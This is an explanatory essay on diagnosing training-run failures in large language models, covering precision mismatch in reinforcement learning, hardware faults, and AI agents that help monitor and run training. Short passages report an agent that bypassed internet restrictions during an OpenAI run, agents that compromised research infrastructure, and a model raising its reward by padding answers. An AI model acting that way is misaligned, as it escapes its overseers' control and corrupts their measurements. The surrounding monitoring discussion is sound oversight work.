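$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four of eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem even though the reward is perfect.

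### Signals that mislead

The loss is a poor guide in these runs because it no longer measures how well the model predicts text. Engineers watch several other signals:

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Average score of the answers | It can rise because the model exploits a flaw in the scoring |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens | It falls when the model becomes rightly confident, and also when it stops exploring |
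| Probability ratio | How far updates have moved the model since it wrote an answer | Rounding moves it too, and opposite errors cancel in the average |
| Answer length | Average number of tokens | Longer answers may contain more reasoning or only more repetition |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in reinforcement-learning runs, describes entropy falling from 0.4 to below 0.05 between steps 20 and 50. The model then writes identical answers, which all receive the same reward. Rewards also stop differing when the problems are so easy that every answer passes or so hard that every answer fails. An engineer can often tell which has happened by reading a few answers. The model needs to explore more if they are identical, but the run needs different problems if they vary and still score the same.

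Entropy can also rise during a collapse, a lasting fall in the reward. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, entropy and the gradient norm surged as the generating and training programs began to assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

### How small disagreements compound

The two programs use different kernels, batch sizes and sometimes number formats, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. They therefore round differently, even with the same parameters. For token $t$ of an answer, the disagreement is

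$$\rho_t = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(t)}{p_{\text{gen}}(t)}$$

and should be exactly 1. For a whole answer of $T$ tokens, *P1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for physics problems, multiplies these ratios:

$$\rho = \rho_1 \times \rho_2 \times \dots \times \rho_T$$

How fast the differences compound depends on whether they point the same way:

| Answer length | Every ratio is 0.999 | Random errors of 0.1% per token | Random errors of 1% per token |
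|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.90 | off by a factor of 1.01 | off by a factor of 1.11 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.37 | 1.03 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.000045 | 1.11 | 2.7 |

Random errors mostly cancel, but if the training program gives every token a probability about 0.1% lower than the generating program did, it gives a 10,000-token answer a probability about 22,000 times smaller. Some methods correct for the disagreement by weighting each answer by $\rho$, the ratio of the training program's probability to the generating program's. When these ratios are this uneven, a few answers dominate the update. Qi and colleagues measured the ratios for whole answers and found that the mismatch grew with length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

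A mismatch on a single token can also harm a run. *LongCat-Next* describes tokens to which the generating program gave a probability above 0.4 and the training program only about 0.01, while the two programs differed by about 0.001 on other tokens in the same answer. The rest of the answer then builds on a token that is very unlikely under the training program.

Many runs also let the generating program use parameters that are a few updates old, which changes the ratio. Engineers can exclude this effect by checking the first step, before any update has changed the model. *Common Pitfalls*, from the documentation of the open-source project verl-omni, describes a run whose average ratio was consistently below 1 at step 1. With the configuration otherwise unchanged, the ratio was about 1 when engineers turned off a feature of the generating program that stored intermediate values in BF16. The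 training program calculated with those values in FP32.

### MiniMax-M1: an error in the output layer

The AI company MiniMax ran into the mismatch while training M1, a 456-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 512 processors. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the reward did not rise. The engineers plotted each token's probability in one program against its probability in the other. The points should have lain on the diagonal, but they were scattered around it.

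A layer-by-layer comparison traced most of the error in M1 to the output layer, which computes a score for every possible next token and had very large activations. Engineers might reasonably have suspected the attention kernels, because most of M1's layers use a newer form of attention that needs less compute, and smaller models with ordinary attention had not shown the problem.

Large values matter because BF16 spaces them widely. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, compared with about 0.000002 for FP32. Rounding to BF16 can therefore shift a score in this range by up to 0.0625. Because probability depends on the exponential of the score, that shift changes an unlikely token's probability by about 6 percent.

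The team switched the output layer to FP32. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose from "0.9x" to "0.99x" (as printed in the report) and stayed there throughout training. The reward then began to rise.

Changing one layer's precision removed most of the disagreement, which is good evidence that it arose in that layer. The evidence that the disagreement alone had held back the reward is weaker, because the report includes no controlled comparison of rewards and the team found that unsuitable optimiser settings could also keep the model from learning. Most of M1's gradients were less than a millionth of Adam's usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, small enough to stall the updates, so the team lowered $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-15}$.

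A run with a correlation of 0.99 can also have a few extreme tokens like those in *LongCat-Next*. The fix does not work for every run either, since Qi and colleagues cite others that collapsed despite an FP32 output layer.

### Number format, kernels or learning rate?

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to BF16. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve 20 to 80 percent of the time, so a sound method should have reached nearly 100 percent accuracy. With GRPO in BF16, accuracy peaked at 73 percent in one training framework and 84 percent in another before it declined. With FP16, it reached 99 percent. But FP16 shrinks every rounding difference, so this result can't show whether coarse rounding is harmful on its own or only when the training and inference programs round differently.

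*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) eliminated the disagreement between the training and generating programs. Its generating program, VeXact, uses the training program's model code and kernels, along with batch-invariant kernels. With ordinary kernels, the number of answers in a batch can change the order of addition, so a token's probability may depend on what else the processor is handling. *IsoExec* (2026), from the developers of the widely used generating program vLLM, defines batch invariance as the absence of this dependence.

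In the study, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with vLLM improved until about step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26. The same model trained with VeXact reached a reward of 0.75. On separate competition problems, the score fell from 0.29 to 0.07 with vLLM and reached 0.53 with VeXact.

Disagreement between the programs can therefore cause a collapse by itself. The experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from batch-dependent kernels, because VeXact removed those kernels and the code differences at the same time. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source run with bit-identical results in both programs, so other teams can build a similar reference run.

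Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) tested number formats on a deliberately trivial task. The reward was higher for shorter answers, so a 0.6-billion-parameter model only had to learn to stop at once:

| Training arithmetic | Generating arithmetic | Learning rate | Did the model learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
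| FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |

Increasing precision only in the training program made things worse. The team traced this to GRPO's safety limit, which makes the software ignore a token once its ratio has moved too far in the intended direction. Suppose the limit is 1.2 and updates have raised a token's true ratio to 1.05. If the difference between the two formats inflates that by 16 percent, the measured ratio is 1.22 and the software ignores the token.

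Hugging Face had first checked whether rounding turned the gradient in the wrong direction. Without the limit, the gradient pointed almost the right way, with a cosine similarity to the correct gradient above 0.95, but with the limit the similarity fell to about 0.55. The team then removed the rounding error from the ratio but kept the FP32 gradient calculation, and the model learned. This intervention is stronger evidence than the table alone.

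Matching formats doesn't always prevent failure, though, and a run can be stable without it. A run that also stored its parameters in BF16 failed at the lower learning rate, perhaps because BF16 rounded away many of the small updates. In Qi and colleagues' tests, training in BF16 while generating in FP32 was stable, but generation took almost three times as long.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the mismatch also depends on how training proceeds. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the mismatch surged and accuracy collapsed at around step 300. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth suppressed the mismatch. They suspect that training moves the parameters into regions where rounding has larger effects. Answer length was an earlier warning sign, rising from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. Their upper bound on the gradient error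 grows with the square of the answer length.

As with pretraining spikes, if a lower learning rate fixes the run, that is weak evidence about the cause. In Hugging Face's test, a higher learning rate fixed the run, probably because the real changes then outweighed the rounding errors. That model had never started to learn, whereas the one in *Beyond Precision* learned for hundreds of steps before it collapsed.

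The explanations are compatible. Different kernels and batch sizes create a disagreement, coarse formats enlarge it, and training may amplify it. The VeXact result suggests that removing the disagreement is enough, at least on mathematics problems with models of up to 30 billion parameters.

Corrections inside the training method have worked less consistently. In *Beyond Precision*, only a method that limits the weight of individual tokens prevented collapse. Qi and colleagues saw a version of that method fail, but a method that discards whole answers with extreme ratios kept the run stable. In the VeXact study, a combination of the two approaches closely tracked the reference run. Without such a reference, engineers have little way of knowing whether a correction has solved the problem or only delayed the collapse.

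### Rare extremes in tool-using runs

The mismatch can go unnoticed in averages for a long time. In a smaller VeXact experiment, the reward with vLLM fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, while the usual measures of how far the model had moved stayed nearly flat.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that learn to use tools, such as search engines or code interpreters. Average loss, reward and entropy stayed stable, but extreme probability ratios became more common in the text the model wrote after a tool call. In text-only contexts, the extremes stayed about the same or shrank.

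The ratio here is the current model's probability for a token divided by a reference copy's. After a tool returns text unlike anything the model would have written, which can happen, the reference copy may give the model's next tokens very low probabilities. An update that raises a token's probability by 0.01 gives a ratio of 1.02 if the probability started at 0.50, but 11 if it started at 0.001. The noise in the gradient grows with the average squared ratio, so a few tokens with very large ratios can account for most of the noise.

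Microsoft added three diagnostics:

- The 95th percentile of the size of the log-ratio, measured separately for text before and after tool calls. If tokens after tool calls make up 4 percent of a batch, all of them could be extreme without affecting the 95th percentile of the whole batch.
- The full distribution of log-ratios early, midway and late in training, which shows whether the extremes are spreading.
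- The effective sample size, commonly calculated as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ for weights $w$. A hundred tokens with a weight of 1 give 100. If one weight rises to 11, the average weight rises only to 1.1, but the effective sample size falls to 55.

Microsoft treats the last of these only as supporting evidence because it depends on how engineers group the data. When the team restricted what the tools could return, the extremes stopped growing, which supports the proposed mechanism. But the experiments were small and short, and the team designed them to make the effect visible. Microsoft says the pattern matches what it has seen in longer-running systems but doesn't publish data from them.

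### Failures that show in the model's behaviour

Engineers also have to read what the model writes. MiniMax found that the model it used to score open-ended answers gave higher scores to longer ones, whatever the quality of their reasoning. The model being trained could therefore raise its reward by padding its answers. Tests before training often failed to prevent this, so the team checked during the run whether answers were getting longer without the model solving more tasks. If they were, the team recalibrated the scoring model.

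Later, as MiniMax raised the length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the ends of answers became garbled. Wrong answers had lengthened faster than right ones, so training mostly penalized the last parts of long answers. The team rebalanced the loss and tightened gradient clipping. It also cut off any answer once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

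Some failures show up in the model's behavior rather than in a training curve. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped a run after an agent in it reached an outside system, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

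## What the engineers knew, case by case

Whatever the kind of failure, a measurement helps engineers diagnose it only if someone knows what the value should have been. For example, SmolLM3's test scores kept rising before the team found the seed error, and they looked wrong only when compared with its predecessor's.

The table gives one case for each of six kinds of knowledge. None of the teams sorted its knowledge this way, and the grouping is an interpretation of accounts that mostly describe solved failures. In most cases the engineers used more than one kind, so some cases could go in a different row.

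| Knowledge and case | Decisive clue | What made it a clue | Where the knowledge was | Did the team establish the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How optimisation behaves: OPT-175B's divergences | The last layer's activations grew as the loss scale collapsed | After a good restart, activations should shrink | The on-call engineers, later the logbook | No |
| How numbers are represented: MiniMax-M1's flat reward | Two programs disagreed mainly in the output layer, which had very large values | BF16 is coarser for large values | Published format specifications | Yes for the disagreement, probably for the reward |
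| What the code is meant to compute: GPT-4.5's rare crash | The run took a seldom-used branch of `torch.sum` | Knowing what that branch should return | PyTorch's public source code | Probably; one fix removed all the symptoms |
| How machines and networks are laid out: BigScience's two crashes | A new job crashed at once, with a different message | The scheduler could assign the same machine again | The scheduler and the cluster's administrators | Yes for a faulty machine, probably for both crashes |
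| What had changed and been tried before: SmolLM3's slow learning | The model did worse than its smaller predecessor | Tensor parallelism was the main untested change | The team's memory and the old model's checkpoints | Yes, by a controlled comparison |
| Which comparison separates two hypotheses: ByteDance's ten runs | Runs from one checkpoint spiked at different steps | Bad data or an ordinary bug should fail at the same step | The engineers' own reasoning, later a tool | Yes, by an offline test |

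Much of this knowledge was public, such as how BF16 spaces its values and the source code of `torch.sum`. But an outsider couldn't have looked up which parts of SmolLM3's software the team had already tested. BigScience's engineers couldn't look up which machine had crashed, because their logs left out the machine names.

OPT-175B is the only case in the table with an unqualified "no". Engineers can compare a suspect processor with a healthy one, or a kernel with a correct version, but the OPT team had no healthy run of the same model to use as a reference. GLM-130B's team also found a remedy that worked before anyone could explain why it worked.

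Documents were of limited help here. Zhang and colleagues largely copied GPT-3's published settings to reduce the risk of instability and took the parameters' starting values from Megatron's code, but the run still diverged. Published settings show what worked for another team, but usually not what to do when they stop working. Logbooks provide some of that information, and ML Engineering calls them one of the best sources for learning to deal with instabilities. Small experiments also provide some, although the abstract of a talk on OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference series, lists the limits of transferring their results to large runs.

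Source code is a more complete record, but it changes quickly. *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 300 issue reports and their fixes from three widely used training programs. The most common causes were misuse of a programming interface (59 reports) and configuration errors (55), which together make up 38 percent of the reports. In many of these cases, the code may have done what its developers intended. The paper attributes such problems partly to how fast the programs change and how many outside libraries they depend on. An engineer's knowledge of last year's version may therefore be wrong today.

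### Is it reasonable to suspect software first?

Zheng and colleagues say that ByteDance's engineers habitually suspect the software first because hardware faults are rare. They call the eventual finding of a hardware fault a "diagnosis of exclusion".

Hardware faults are common in large training runs. They caused about 78 percent of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training, but only six of the 419 were hardware failures that reported no error. That share understates how often hardware causes the failures that routine checks can't explain, because most of the other interruptions came with an error message that pointed to the cause. Two of the 20 hard cases that ByteDance's engineers examined with OpGuard were hardware faults, which suggests a share of roughly 10 percent, though the sample is very small.

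Whether to start with the software also depends on how long each investigation takes. Suppose the cause is hardware with probability $p$ and software otherwise. Checking the hardware takes time $H$, investigating the software takes time $S$, and each investigation finds the cause if it is there. The expected times are

$$\text{software first: } S + pH \qquad\qquad \text{hardware first: } H + (1-p)S$$

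so checking the hardware first is quicker if

$$p > \frac{H}{H+S}$$

If checking the software takes four days, the median for manual diagnosis in the OpGuard cases, and checking the hardware takes three, starting with the hardware makes sense only if $p$ is above 43 percent. At 10 percent, the engineers were right to start with the software. SDCHunter's first phase takes about an hour, which lowers the threshold to about 1 percent. Zheng and colleagues now start by determining whether an anomaly comes from the hardware, and this calculation supports that order.

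The engineers may still have kept to the right order for too long. Suppose they start with a 10 percent chance of a hardware fault and then spend a week on tests that would have found 80 percent of possible software causes. If they find nothing, the chance of a hardware fault has risen to

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20} \approx 36\%$$

A team that waits to rule out every software explanation may wait a very long time, since someone can always think of another. It would do better to set a time limit for the software search in advance.

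Passing a quick stress test doesn't rule out a hardware fault. Generic tests missed more than 60 percent of ByteDance's defective processors. If the chance of a hardware fault is 10 percent before testing, and the machines pass a test that catches 40 percent of such faults, the chance falls only to about 6 percent.

The right value of $p$ also changes over time. According to Deciphr AI's notes on the GPT-4.5 discussion, failure rates start high on a new generation of hardware and drop significantly later in the run. Faults also develop with age, as many of ByteDance's did. Engineers who learned on a well-tested cluster may therefore underestimate hardware faults when they move to a new one, or when the old one ages.

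### Other ways experience misled

In a training run, the mistake can be far from the line that crashes, so starting at that line works less well than it does in an ordinary program, where the two are usually close. ByteDance's engineers looked for the embedding race in the step where the symptom appeared, but it had happened one step earlier. The wrong token count crashed a line of code that was correct.

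Silent hardware faults can take much longer to cause visible symptoms. Zheng and colleagues recorded all the tensors on defective processors and found wrong values well before the loss changed. They estimate that a fault that appears in only 0.01 percent of replays takes about 10,000 steps to become visible and may corrupt ten or more checkpoints by then. An engineer who knows to check the steps before the symptom may still not look back far enough, and may restart the run from a damaged checkpoint.

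A good track record can also mislead engineers. OpenAI's team trusted `torch.sum` based on evidence from other branches of the function, Marin trusted a design without QK-norm based on evidence from other model sizes, and Hugging Face trusted its tensor-parallel code based on trials that probably contained the same error.

Engineers also have to guess how many faults they are looking for. In the GPT-4.5 run, problems that looked like separate bugs had a single cause. The reverse happened in Rockset, a data service that ChatGPT uses for search, where OpenAI's engineers assumed that one bug was causing crashes, but there were two. Rockset isn't a training system, but the same reasoning applies. InfoQ's *OpenAI Fixes 18-Year-Old GNU libunwind Bug by Treating Crash Debugging Like Epidemiology* (2026) reports that functions in Rockset seemed to return to invalid memory addresses, and that the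 stack pointer, which tracks a program's position in its working memory, seemed to shift by 8 bytes while a function was running. The engineers spent weeks on the crashes and had strong evidence against every explanation they could think of.

Suppose one bug causes 60 of 100 crashes and another causes the remaining 40. An engineer who assumes that one explanation must cover every crash will reject the correct explanation of the first bug because it doesn't fit 40 crashes, and the correct explanation of the second because it doesn't fit 60. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes analysing the crashes as a population instead. With enough crashes, engineers can look for groups that differ in some consistent way and then explain each group separately.

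The same approach could help with loss spikes. If some of a run's spikes come from growing attention logits and others from a defective processor, QK-norm will remove only the first kind. A team that expects a single cause might then wrongly conclude that QK-norm didn't help. But a training run may have far too few spikes for reliable statistics, so engineers would have to separate them by details such as which layer changed first.

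### How few people have the knowledge

Hangs show why debugging expertise can become concentrated. Liu and colleagues note that a timeout can involve the model's code, the training framework, data loading or checkpoint saving, and doesn't clearly belong to any one team. Finding the cause typically takes hours to days, and sometimes weeks. At Meta, a few engineers become the debugging experts, while everyone else "loses days relearning the same playbook" during on-call shifts.

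This arrangement can reinforce itself. If colleagues bring every difficult hang to the same three people, those three get nearly all the practice. Because the experts are faster, the arrangement also works well in the short term, and a team under pressure has little reason to change it.

OPT-175B's logbook records the round-the-clock work of nine people. That is a small group for a run on 992 processors, though others at Meta might also have been able to do the work. A small group also helps with diagnosis, because each engineer has probably seen many of the run's earlier failures and knows what the team has already tried.

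The evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. According to Deciphr AI's notes, a speaker said that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort". Experience and better systems have since made retraining a model like GPT-4 more manageable, according to the same notes. If a much smaller team could now do that, it might be because the software contains much of what the original team worked out. The smaller team could use that software without being able to rebuild or repair it, so its size wouldn't show that only a few people have the knowledge.

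Diagnosis can also be harder when knowledge is spread across groups. According to the same notes, OpenAI's machine-learning and systems engineers began working closely together on GPT-4.5 six to nine months before the run, and this work shaped the model's design. An engineer from one group might not know why part of the model was designed as it was, so if that part fails, finding the cause could take someone from each group.

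None of these accounts measures how many people could have made a particular diagnosis. They are good evidence that a few people do most of the difficult work, but weaker evidence that nobody else could learn to do it.

### Knowledge built into tools

Engineers have built some of this knowledge into software, so that the next person doesn't have to work it out again. The person who uses the software still needs to understand part of the problem:

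| What engineers learned | Where it went | What a user still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Large FP16 sums overflow and small terms vanish | A rescaling step in OPT's code | Why the step is there, and whether the number format still requires it |
| Copies that do the same work should agree exactly | SDCHunter | Whether healthy copies really would agree |
| The first difference matters more than the symptom | OpGuard | Which of the two runs is right |
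| The ranks' records have to be lined up | `fr_trace` | Why the code made the ranks differ |
| All ranks must make the same decision about an exchange | PyTorch Monarch, a central controller | What to do when a machine or the network fails |

OPT's rescaling step is the simplest example. To average a gradient over $N$ ranks, a program can add the values and divide by $N$. With 992 ranks and a gradient of 100 on each, the sum is 99,200, which exceeds FP16's limit of 65,504 and becomes infinite. Dividing by 992 before adding avoids the overflow but loses small gradients. A gradient of 0.00001 becomes about 0.00000001, which FP16 rounds to zero.

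Zhang and colleagues divide the gradients by $\sqrt{N}$, about 31.5, before adding them and again afterwards. The large gradients now add up to about 3,150, and the small ones remain above zero. An engineer who doesn't know the reason for the two divisions could easily merge them to tidy up the code. The run might work for weeks before the gradients became large or small enough to cause trouble. With BF16's wider range, the same change would rarely matter.

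SDCHunter is harder to maintain. Its comparison is valid only while training stays deterministic, so Zheng and colleagues had to rewrite some kernels by hand, including those that send tokens to experts. If someone adds a kernel whose result depends on thread timing, healthy copies will produce different results and the tool may flag a good machine as faulty. Maintainers therefore have to understand which operations are sensitive to order and check each new kernel.

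An engineer using SDCHunter also has to know that its comparison fails if every copy is corrupted in the same way, because the copies will all agree and the tool will have no reliable majority. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely, but if it happens they fall back on machines known to be healthy and the manufacturer's diagnostics. They also advise teams to keep the exact workload that triggered an alarm, because a rare fault may not appear in any other test, and without that workload a team may have no practical way to confirm it.

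Monarch goes further by using a central controller, which can keep the order of collective operations the same on every rank instead of leaving it to each rank's own code. Liu and colleagues expect this to prevent many hangs that start when ranks take different paths through the code, but hardware and infrastructure failures will still occur. Engineers may then see fewer hangs, with a larger share caused by hardware or infrastructure. Looking for a misplaced condition in the code, which works well now, would become less useful.

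## What AI agents do in the running of training today

Meta and OpenAI both report using AI agents on training runs, but the word "debugging" in such reports can cover very different work. It helps to separate four levels:

| What the agent does | Example | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises logs | Lists the last operation each rank completed | Hide a clue from the engineer |
| Follows a set procedure | Groups the ranks and finds the earliest mismatch | Send the engineer to the wrong code |
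| Proposes a new cause | Suggests that one rank skipped a batch the others processed | Waste time on the wrong test |
| Changes a live run | Removes a machine or lowers the learning rate | Lose work or damage the model |

The last level, changing a live run, depends more on what an agent is permitted to do than on how well it understands the failure. Automated systems have restarted live runs for years without diagnosing what went wrong. For new kinds of failure, the hard part is proposing a cause that isn't in any written procedure.

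### Hung jobs at Meta

Liu and colleagues (June 2026) describe most clearly how agents and engineers divide the work. After the watchdog aborts a hung job, the agent runs the search described earlier, from lining up the ranks' records to suggesting probes. Engineers check the proposed cause and write the fix. They also give the agent "a little directional support" during the search, though it's unclear how much or how often.

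Most of this work follows a procedure, and `fr_trace` already does part of it with fixed rules. The agent also works out why the ranks differ, which requires reading unfamiliar code. New model features keep creating new ways for ranks to get out of sync, and the agent can investigate the resulting hang before anyone has written a rule for it. Such a hang is a novel failure as defined here, so the agent does sometimes work at the third level.

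The agent has a lot of help, though, because the procedure specifies what sort of answer to expect, usually a condition in the code that evaluated differently on different ranks. ByteDance's hang came from defective computing cores instead. An agent investigating that hang would have to conclude that the code was fine, and a plausible-looking condition somewhere in a large training program could easily distract it.

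Liu and colleagues say the approach has worked well for them. They publish no success rate, number of cases or comparison with engineers working alone, so although their first-hand account is useful, another team can't tell from it how often to believe the agent. They also suggest, as a possible extension, having an agent watch for mismatched operations while a job is still running.

### Watching runs at OpenAI

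In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* announced that a team had used early versions of this coding model to debug its own training. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped the researchers monitor and debug the run by tracking patterns during training, proposing fixes, and building applications that let them compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier models.

The agent therefore got at least as far as proposing fixes. OpenAI doesn't describe any specific failure from the run, or say who found the cause and who applied the fix. A "fix" could have been a new diagnosis or a known setting that somebody had forgotten. The more specific examples in the announcement come from the product. Engineers used Codex to find bugs in how the software assembled the model's input and to work out why a cache, a store of reusable results, was so rarely useful. During the launch, the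 model also changed a live system by adjusting the number of processors as traffic rose and fell, but that system was serving users rather than training a model.

By the summer, agents were doing more of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text that its researchers' agents produced by type of task and finds that run monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions.

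This is decent evidence that researchers now often ask an agent before they ask a colleague. It's weaker evidence that the agents' answers are right, because someone who gets a convincing wrong answer also has no reason to post a question. Researchers would presumably notice experiments that stayed broken, but an experiment can finish and still be wrong, as SmolLM3's trial runs probably were.

### Acting on a live run

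The best-known case of an agent operating a real run is from July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, a fairly vague prompt to carry out Luna's post-training, the stage after pretraining. Sol found suitable configurations, chose processors, launched the training script and checked that it was running correctly.

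OpenAI first presented this as something a team of senior researchers might once have done. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job. He estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks. The work is still impressive, but The Decoder mentions no failure that Sol had to diagnose. It is also much easier to give an agent control of launching a run from a nearly complete configuration than of a run that is diverging for unknown reasons.

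Companies that use agents on other production systems have written more about when an agent may act alone. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, set out five levels of autonomy for keeping Google's services running:

| Level | What software may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor | Everything else |
| 1 | Investigate and suggest a cause | Approve and carry out any action |
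| 2 | Carry out an approved change | Approve it |
| 3 | Approve and carry out changes in well-defined situations | Handle novel situations |
| 4 | Work out and carry out a response of several steps | No required role |

On this scale, handling novel failures comes last, after permission to make routine changes without asking. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also require every tool an agent uses to support a dry run, which predicts an action's effect before anything changes. For a training run, the nearest equivalent is to try the change on a copy of a checkpoint. This would work for a lower learning rate, but it would work badly for a fault that appears only when thousands of processors run together, because the dry run would need nearly the whole cluster.

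*Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) describes a similar progression for production incidents at Meta. Agents there began by auditing services and are now most useful for proposing causes. Meta is starting to let them make low-risk, reversible changes, such as undoing a configuration change, during business hours and under supervision.

Few of the interesting changes to a training run are easy to reverse. If an agent lowers the learning rate and the diagnosis turns out to be wrong a thousand updates later, restoring the old value doesn't undo those updates. Engineers would have to return to a checkpoint and lose the work done since. Removing a machine is much safer because a tested standby can take its place. Conventional software already handles such replacements well.

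OpenAI also has a more immediate reason for caution, because agents have compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July 2026, after discovering this, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in isolated environments. It restored the service with significant additional restrictions. Under the rules for its later Astra models, automated monitoring covers all internal work in which the models use tools, and it alerts people who can stop the job.

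### How often the proposed cause is right

Unlike the training accounts, Mitra gives accuracy figures, which cover more than 1,000 incidents in Meta's other services. The agent's first hypothesis about the cause was right about 40 percent of the time. When an agent and a senior engineer investigated the same incident independently, their leading hypotheses matched about 80 percent of the time.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If they describe the same 100 incidents and the same hypotheses, the agent is right in 40 and agrees with the engineer in 80, so the two agree on a wrong cause in at least 40, and the engineer is right in at most 60. More likely, the figures come from different samples or count hypotheses differently. Either way, a team that grades its agent by agreement with experts may not be measuring whether the diagnosis is correct, particularly for failures that mislead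 experts too. For example, most ByteDance engineers would have agreed with an agent that blamed the software for errors caused by a defective processor.

The median time from detecting an incident to mitigating it fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. This result is for engineers and agents working together, and it compares different periods, so other improvements at Meta may have contributed. An agent whose first hypothesis is wrong can still save the engineer time if it has gathered the relevant measurements.

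Much of the agent's method comes from people. In Mitra's example, error rates on a recommendation service rose five minutes after a configuration change. The agent followed a senior engineer's written sequence of checks, ruled out recent code releases and unhealthy machines, and proposed reversing the change. The on-call engineer checked the evidence and approved. The incident was new but had a familiar kind of cause, and the engineer afterwards revised the sequence so that the agent would look at configuration changes sooner.

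An early version of Meta's agent made confident recommendations from incomplete evidence, and engineers learned to ignore them. Meta then required the agent to cite a specific data query and its result for every conclusion. The same rule would suit a training run, but an agent can cite only data that was recorded. If a gradient was corrupted and nobody fingerprinted it before the ranks averaged their gradients, the agent would have no record of the corruption to cite.

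### Crashes that neither staff nor ChatGPT could explain

In OpenAI's investigation of the Rockset crashes, mentioned earlier, people and a model divided the work after the obvious explanations had failed. The crashes were in a data service, not a training run, so the case is only a comparison, but the problem was new. According to Bronson, ChatGPT couldn't find an explanation that fitted the evidence either.

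The engineers had ruled out hardware early because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They examined individual crashes in detail and spent days reconstructing one from the contents of memory. They also searched the logs for every similar crash, but corrupted stack traces made the searches unreliable.

The team then switched from investigating single crashes to studying all the crashes together. ChatGPT wrote a script that downloaded the first part of each memory dump, extracted the processor's registers, removed known false positives, and labelled the crash as a return to an empty address, a shifted stack pointer, or something else. The team ran it on every production crash from the previous year.

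The two patterns were immediately distinguishable. The shifted stack pointers all occurred in one region, began on a clear date and never affected virtual machines that had been running for a long time. Engineers traced them to one physical machine. Several weeks of stress tests on that machine failed to reproduce the fault, but the crashes stopped once it was out of service.

The other crashes were spread across regions. Once the engineers had excluded the faulty machine's crashes, they could reconsider an idea they had wrongly rejected, that the program crashed while handling exceptions (its mechanism for dealing with errors). They read the source code of GNU libunwind, the library responsible, and found that it moved the stack pointer one instruction before it finished reading data from the old part of the stack. If the operating system delivered a signal in that gap, it could overwrite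 the data.

The gap lasted about $10^{-10}$ seconds, so the first reaction was that this must be too rare to matter. The team checked with a rough estimate. Signals arrived every $10^{-2}$ seconds of processor time, and an overloaded machine could produce $10^4$ exceptions per second:

$$\frac{10^{-10}}{10^{-2}} \times 10^4 = 10^{-4} \text{ crashes per second}$$

That is about one crash every three hours on such a machine, more than enough to explain the dozen or more crashes a day across the service.

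ChatGPT's script made the decisive comparison practical, because inspecting the dumps by hand had been too slow. But people chose what to compare before ChatGPT wrote the script. Bronson doesn't say whether, instead of another hypothesis, anyone asked ChatGPT for a different way to investigate, so we can't conclude that it would have failed to suggest one if asked. Still, the case shows that a model can be very useful in diagnosing a new kind of failure without proposing the cause.

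### The laboratories' automation figures

Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work counted as led by Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. These widely quoted figures do not settle how much agents can do in the running of training.

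OpenAI estimated how long individual tasks would take a person and had an AI classifier judge whether the agent succeeded. It reported that over roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The analysis excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

People sometimes repeat this as "more than half needed intervention", which is slightly stronger, because an intervention might have saved a task from failing or only sped it up. OpenAI does say that agents still require significant steering. The figure also covers only successful tasks. If 70 of 100 tasks succeeded, fewer than 35 succeeded without help, and the other 30 failed with or without it.

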